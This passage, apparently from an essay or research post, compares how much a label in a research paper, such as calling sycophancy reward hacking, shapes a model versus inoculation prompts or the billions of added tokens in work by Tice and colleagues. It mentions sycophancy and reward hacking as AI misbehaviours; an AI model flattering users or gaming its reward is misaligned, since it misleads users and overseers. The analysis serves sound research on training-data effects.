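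A label in a research paper also has much less influence on a model than one in a training prompt. An inoculation prompt accompanies every example of the behaviour, and Tice and colleagues added more than five billion tokens of documents to get their effects. A paper that classifies sycophancy as reward hacking adds perhaps twenty thousand tokens to a training set of trillions. Thousands of papers and news stories using the same term might have a combined effect, but nobody has measured this.
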